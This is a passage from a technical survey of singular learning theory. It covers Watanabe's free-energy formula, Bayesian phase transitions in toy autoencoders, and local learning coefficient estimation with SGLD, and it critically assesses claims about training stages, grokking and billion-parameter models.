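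This is quite possible, because the published constant covers only the prior density at each polygon. The Gaussian integral behind BIC also contributes a factor of √(2π) for every direction in which the loss curves upward. The 6-gon has three more such directions than the 5-gon, which favours it by (3/2) log 2π = 2.76 and almost exactly cancels the prior constant. The published prediction also omits constants that depend on the curvatures in these directions and on how far the 5-gon's free parameters can vary.

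The experiment therefore confirms that the transition happens in the predicted direction and at roughly the predicted scale, but it cannot confirm the predicted sample size to better than a factor of about two.

### When the prediction survives a finite sample

The formula describes behavior at large n, but a transition happens at a particular n, which may be too small for constant terms to be ignored. At n = 600, the complexity penalties of the 5-gon and the 6-gon differ by only 9.6, so a constant of 2 or 3 matters. Constants matter less when ΔL is small compared with Δλ, because the crossing then comes at a larger n, where Δλ log n is larger.

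The transition is also gradual on the scale of this experiment. With the published losses, the odds take about 255 observations to shift from ten to one in favor of the 5-gon to ten to one in favor of the 6-gon.

Sampling noise is a separate problem. As in a near-tie, the difference between the two solutions' total losses on a sample of n observations fluctuates by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference for a single observation. For the two polygons, σ calculated from their published arrow lengths and biases is about 0.17 on the published loss scale, eight times the mean difference of 0.02055. It is this large because the 5-gon does much worse on the one observation in six that contains the ignored feature, and slightly better on the others.

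At n = 601, the 6-gon's advantage in total loss is 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The crossing would move by roughly 230 observations in either direction from one dataset to another. Averaging over ten datasets reduces this variation to about 75 observations, which is still comparable to the width of the observed interval.

More generally, the prediction holds up if σ√n is small compared with Δλ log n at the crossing. Since nΔL is about equal to Δλ log n there, the ratio of noise to penalty is

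√[(σ²/ΔL) / (Δλ log n)].

As Nagayasu and Watanabe state it, the noise condition keeps σ²/ΔL below a fixed bound when B is an optimal solution. The ratio then shrinks, though only like 1/√(log n). The condition doesn't cover two suboptimal solutions. If they have nearly equal expected losses but err on different inputs, σ²/ΔL is very large, and the formula cannot predict a definite critical n.

So the prediction is most reliable for solutions that differ clearly in LLC, differ little in loss, and make similar predictions on most inputs.

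### Jumps that do not come from λ

A posterior can also jump when the true distribution varies instead of n. Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes such transitions in small ReLU networks. *Phase Transitions in Attention*, by Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), derives a jump that depends on the amount of data, in a model closer to language models.

Lavie and colleagues study a single attention layer, the component a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence. The layer's task is to output the previous token at each position. In language models, a copy head that does this is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that continues repeated patterns. Lavie and colleagues integrate out the weights to obtain a posterior over attention patterns, then reduce it to two numbers that measure how much the layer attends to all tokens equally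 and how much it attends to the previous one.

With standard softmax attention, the negative log posterior has two minima, one close to uniform attention and one where the layer copies. The lowest point moves abruptly from the first to the second at about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and networks sampled with SGLD both matched the predicted curve closely. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the layer first goes through a continuous transition to attending to all tokens equally, then shifts gradually towards copying.

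The softmax jump resembles the one from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, since more data lets a better-fitting solution overcome a penalty. Here, though, the penalty grows with the sequence length L rather than with the amount of data, as λ log n does. It comes from the Gaussian prior on the attention scores and is proportional to their square. The scores must be of order log L to pick out one of L tokens, so the penalty is of order (log L)². The improvement in fit is proportional to P/L, where P is the number of training sequences. Setting the two equal gives a critical P of order L(log L)².

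The limits also differ. Watanabe's formula applies to a fixed model as n grows. Lavie and colleagues let the width and the sequence length grow, and scale the noise and the prior so that the fit and the prior penalty both carry the same large factor. Their theory omits the log-determinant terms, which measure the volume of fluctuations and are smaller in this limit. Volume still plays a part, because the prior reflects how many weight settings produce each attention pattern, but no learning coefficient enters the prediction. An abrupt change at a critical amount of data is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a trade-off in λ.

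### Steps during gradient descent

In the other half of their study, Chen and colleagues trained networks with stochastic gradient descent on datasets of 1,000 observations. One set of runs started near a 4-gon, and another started from 400 posterior samples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the losses of known polygons and dropped suddenly between them. In one typical run, the network went from a 4-gon with two positive biases to one with a single positive bias, and then to a 5-gon. Each time the loss fell, the estimated LLC rose. The estimates for the most degenerate 4-gons were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, but the ordering of the solutions was still right.

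These are dynamical transitions, in which training time changes and n stays fixed. Chen and colleagues note that dynamical transitions need not be related to Bayesian ones, but they conjecture that every dynamical transition in neural network training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

If we ignore the constants, the hypothesis requires little more than that the LLC rises whenever the loss falls, because the free energies then cross at some n. A transition that lowered both would be evidence against it. If successive transitions in training occur in the same order as their Bayesian counterparts, the hypothesis also predicts that each one reduces the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. The observed transitions fit both patterns. For two transitions between very degenerate 4-gons, however,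 the free energies cross at such a small n that Chen and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

The converse fails in their experiments, where the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest in the posterior, never appeared in training. They suggest that high-loss barriers may separate such regions, or that the transition is possible but very unlikely at each step. In *toy models of superposition 2*, an informal replication with binary inputs, Neubauer and Assis also found that training from randomly perturbed 4-gons seldom reached a 6-gon. A few runs suggested that a larger step size would make this more common.

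Some gradient descent runs also went from the 5-gon to 5+, although at n = 1,000 the posterior samples contained more 5-gons than 5+ solutions. With the published losses and constants dropped, the formula predicts that 5+ becomes more probable than the 5-gon at about n = 1,590. These runs moved to a region with less posterior probability because gradient descent follows the loss on the data it has. The hypothesis allows this, since it requires only that a crossing exist at some sample size. But this means we can't use the critical n to predict when a network will change during training, or whether it will change at all.

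## Does the formula explain stages in the training of neural networks?

One can calculate the LLC exactly for the polygons of the toy autoencoder, but not for a transformer, so studies of larger networks estimate it. Most use the estimator that Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced along with the LLC.

### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

The estimator uses the relation behind WBIC, that nL_n averaged over the tempered posterior exceeds its value at the optimum by about λ/β. Applied near a trained setting w*, this gives

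λ̂ = nβ [average of L_n(w) near w* − L_n(w*)].

The average is over settings drawn from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

SGLD draws the samples of w near w*. Each step moves w slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls it back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. At a degenerate solution, much of this movement is in directions where the loss barely rises, so the average loss over the samples stays low.

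The inverse temperature β sets how much the loss counts against the noise, and is usually 1/log n, as in WBIC. The localization strength γ sets how tightly the sampler is tied to w*. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for the quadratic case that shows the effect of both. A direction in which the loss has curvature μ adds

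½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ when μ is far above γ/(nβ) and close to 0 when μ is far below it. The estimator thus counts directions steeper than a threshold, and raising β or lowering γ lowers the threshold. If every curvature is either large or exactly zero, the count is the same over a wide range of β and equals λ. If the curvatures are spread over many scales, it keeps changing.

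An experiment in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* probably shows the effect of this threshold. It fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to inputs from a short interval. The learning coefficient estimates fell below half the number of coefficients, and the shortfall grew as the interval narrowed. The likelier cause is that high powers are close to zero on a short interval. Between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰⁰ never exceeds 10⁻³⁰, so changing its coefficient has no measurable effect on the loss. The paper instead attributes the shortfall to different polynomials agreeing on a restricted domain, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, so the model is regular.

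### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator throughout the training of two networks. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression. It read pairs (x, y) generated by a noisy linear function and predicted the next y. The function changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer it from the sequence, which is called in-context learning.

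Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and marked a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was near zero. They then looked for changes in the network between these boundaries.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions; learns common three- and four-token sequences |
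| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads; learns in context |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Makes the best prediction without context, which is zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; final normalization weights collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |

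Some of the matches are close. The language model came nearest to pure bigram prediction around the boundary between LM1 and LM2, when it was within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Other matches are looser. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before their attention patterns or the network's outputs showed any sign of induction.

Training with different random seeds produced similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues also computed statistics of the Hessian for the regression network, but these statistics did not show the same clear boundaries between stages.

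These checks show that the LLC curve is reproducible and contains information that standard curvature statistics do not capture, but they do not show that degeneracy causes the changes. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question to future work, despite the word "drives" in their title. They drew the stage boundaries first and then searched for matching changes, and they found none in a fifth stage of each run.

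### When the LLC falls

In stages LM3, LR3 and LR4 the estimated LLC fell, whereas the Bayesian trade-off predicts a rise. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a fall in λ at constant loss still lowers the free energy. But ignoring constant terms, it does so at every large n, so there is no critical sample size at which the posterior would switch to the region with lower λ.

During LR3 and LR4, the regression network's performance on typical sequences kept improving while its LLC fell. This counts against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, unless the neglected constants make the free energies cross or the estimates are wrong.

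Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem. They conjecture that the collapsing normalization weights explain part of the fall, because once those weights reach zero, many other parameters no longer affect the output.

### Grokking

The LLC also falls during grokking, where a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly learns to generalise. Since the memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss, the λ log n term should determine which has the lower free energy.

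Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks with a squared activation and 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53. Over 100 seeds, the average LLC estimate, computed from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, followed almost the same path until the end of grokking, so the LLC added little information beyond ordinary curvature during the transition. Afterward, the trace rose while the LLC kept falling.

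Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but the formulas do not establish their proposal that the memorising solution has the higher value. With modulus p and K hidden units, they put λ between p(2p−1)/2 and pK/2 for memorisation and at K(3p−1)/2 for a generic generalising solution. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is between about 2,783 and 27,136 for memorising and is 80,896 for generalising, which is the opposite order.

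The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorisation formula holds the first-layer weights fixed and counts only the second layer. The generalising value would be lower if the network used only some of its units. At 79 per active unit, it would fall below the top of the memorising range with fewer than 344 active units. However, the final LLC estimates grew in proportion to the network's width, which suggests that the extra units in wider networks are not simply idle. The evidence that λ falls during grokking therefore comes only from the LLC estimates.

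It is less clear whether free energy also predicts how long grokking takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory* borrows a law from chemistry in which reaction time depends exponentially on energy. Of 500 networks trained on 40 per cent of the sums modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay was only weakly correlated with the change in free energy. In chemistry, however, the reaction time depends on the energy barrier between two states, and the experiment measured only the difference in free energy between the end points. A repeat with 60 toy autoencoders was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

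### A billion parameters

Ji and colleagues tested a much larger model, Pythia-1B, a public language model with 154 saved training checkpoints. The task was to choose the correct closing bracket in a nested sequence. They first used interventions to identify which 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks were responsible. They also trained a linear probe to read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket from the model's internal activations. The share of variance the probe explained rose from 3 to 68 per cent over training.

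They then ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint. Across checkpoints, the median correlation between a component's SGLD measure and the probe score was 0.75, or 0.46 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. For changes between adjacent checkpoints, it was 0.05, or 0.02 with the same controls. So the SGLD measure and the bracket representation developed over the same long period, but there is almost no evidence that they changed together from one checkpoint to the next. Agreement between adjacent checkpoints matters more for using changes in the LLC to tell when a structure forms.

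The probe may be partly responsible for the weak result. None of the other measures that Ji and colleagues tried, including gradient size and the effect of removing a component, tracked the probe's short-term changes either. The trace of each component's Fisher matrix was more strongly related to the effect of removing that component, with a correlation of 0.51 for changes between adjacent checkpoints. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own removal effect with the median over all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model.

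The most favourable result at this scale may also partly reflect a shared trend. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. In theory, a lower λ allows coarser rounding. For the checkpoints included in the fit, the required precision rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² = 0.98. This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about complexity. But precision and LLC both rose during training, and a common trend can produce a high correlation even if their short-term changes are unrelated.

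### How reliable are the estimates?

In Ji and colleagues' main sweep, the sampler did not stay near the trained solution. In a sample of cases they examined, it typically moved the weights by 4.8 times their usual size. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on the bracket task rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. An estimate made that far from the solution reflects how the network breaks down rather than the geometry around the solution.

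The ​public software's standard settings caused a different problem. At least 21 of 24 estimates of λ were negative, although λ cannot be. Pythia was not trained specifically on brackets, so its checkpoints are not minima of the bracket loss, and the sampler easily found parameters with a lower loss. Cai calculates that for a linear loss with gradient g, the estimate equals −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. A larger γ reduces this error, but Ji and colleagues needed a γ of about 700,000 to keep the sampler where the model's predictions are preserved, and at that value the loss had almost no influence on the samples.

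The estimate depends just as much on the choice of β. Ji and colleagues used the measured curvatures to calculate the quadratic part of the estimate over a wide range of temperatures. Across much of the range, it grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ and never levelled off, so no choice of β gives a value one can read as λ.

Close to the trained weights, terms beyond the quadratic contributed only about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. The estimate there is a count of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, and it reflects almost none of the higher-order degeneracy that makes λ differ from half the rank of the Hessian. This is compatible with Hoogland and colleagues' Hessian check, because such a count can behave differently from a trace, as it did in Pythia.

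A short SGLD run with a fixed step size is also not guaranteed to sample the intended distribution, and long, curved valleys make good sampling harder. In about 90 per cent of the single-component runs, the average loss was still rising between the first and second halves of the retained samples. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) list the amount of computation and the accuracy of sampling at scale as concerns in *Symmetries and Singularities*.

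The best defence of the estimator is its performance where λ is known. Lau and colleagues found it accurate on deep linear networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory* studies two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and rank r, for which λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so its shape was right but its coefficients were 13 to 14 per cent too small. These are favourable cases, though, because the networks were trained to a minimum and the flat directions come from a known symmetry.

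Cai corrects for one source of error, the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. The method evaluates the loss at each sampled parameter setting on several batches, uses the differences between the results to estimate the variance from batch noise, and subtracts it from the total. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, the uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100, while the corrected one rose again after a mid-training low. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. The correction applies to Imai's variance estimator, not to the formula that Hoogland and colleagues used, and it cannot correct the error that arises when the sampler explores the wrong region.

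*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) estimates a single direction's contribution to λ without sampling. The method finds a direction that the network has stopped using, moves the weights along it, and measures how fast the Fisher information grows. If the Fisher information grows as t^(2(k−1)) at distance t, the direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. For one transformer block where theory predicts k = 2, the method gave 1.95. It works only where such a direction has formed, and combining directions into a total λ requires knowing how they intersect.

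### Training is not Bayesian updating

Watanabe's formula describes how a posterior changes as the sample size n grows, and no theorem justifies substituting training time for n. This is the main objection to using the formula to explain training stages, and better estimates would not remove it.

Gradient descent can produce stages without a Bayesian trade-off. One example is a network with two weights that computes f(x) = abx, where the true function is f(x) = x and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The origin is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If training starts at a = b = δ, with δ small, both weights at first grow like δe^t. The loss stays near ½ until about t = log(1/δ) and then drops quickly to zero. The plateau lasts about 7 units of time for δ = 0.001 and about 14 for δ = 0.000001. The time of the drop depends on the starting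 point, not on n or λ.

The origin has no LLC in this example, because every ball around it contains settings with a lower loss. The estimator still returns a number, but that number depends on γ and can have either sign, because by the quadratic formula a direction that curves downwards adds a negative amount if γ is strong enough to hold the sampler in place. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the LLC is defined only at local minima, and report that strong localization gives stable estimates throughout training, but a stable estimate at a saddle point is still not a learning coefficient. If the plateaus of a real network are slow passages near saddles, the LLC curve may still be a useful diagnostic, but Watanabe's theorem does not explain it.

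The theorem therefore does not answer Levine's question of which solutions gradient descent selects. Gradient descent with a constant step size sometimes behaves like sampling from a tempered posterior, which partly connects the theorem to training. Cullen and colleagues rely on this approximation, but they too say that the full theoretical connection remains open.

### A pull towards more singular solutions

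Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, takes a step towards such a connection. The paper studies an idealised form of noisy gradient descent,

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss, B is random motion of equal strength in every direction, and β is the inverse of the learning rate. The process starts at zero loss, and β goes to infinity. It then has to stay on the set where V = 0, but it can still move along that set.

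For the one-unit network's error, a²b², suppose the process starts on the line b = 0, at distance a from the crossing. The width of the valley around the line is proportional to 1/a, so the valley widens towards the crossing. Noise keeps pushing the process up the valley's sides, and the gradient pushes it back down and slightly towards the wider end. Larsson calculates heuristically that the average drift along the line is −1/a, which is strong enough to bring the process to the crossing and hold it there. λ is 1/2 everywhere on the two lines, but the crossing has the higher multiplicity, m = 2. If the error is a⁴b² instead, a process that starts on the line b = 0, where λ = 1/2, ends up on the line a = 0, where λ = 1/4, and keeps moving along it.

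For general losses, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into pieces with the same λ and m. The theorem identifies a candidate limiting motion on each piece, and this motion can leave the piece only by reaching a more singular one or the edge of the region under study. This suggests that noisy training at zero loss drifts towards solutions with lower λ. At learning rate η, the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, whereas the initial descent takes about 1/η. Such a delay would fit grokking, and the usual trade-off does not predict a fall in λ at constant loss. The theorem does not cover stages such as LM4, in which a network lowers its loss by developing new structure.

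Several gaps remain even at zero loss. Larsson proves that the mathematical forms describing the motion converge, but not that the process itself does. Joining the motions on different pieces into one path is also still an open problem. The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, which excludes many ReLU networks, and that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Its λ is also that of the loss on one fixed training set, not of the expected loss as in Watanabe's formula, and Larsson leaves the relation between the two open.
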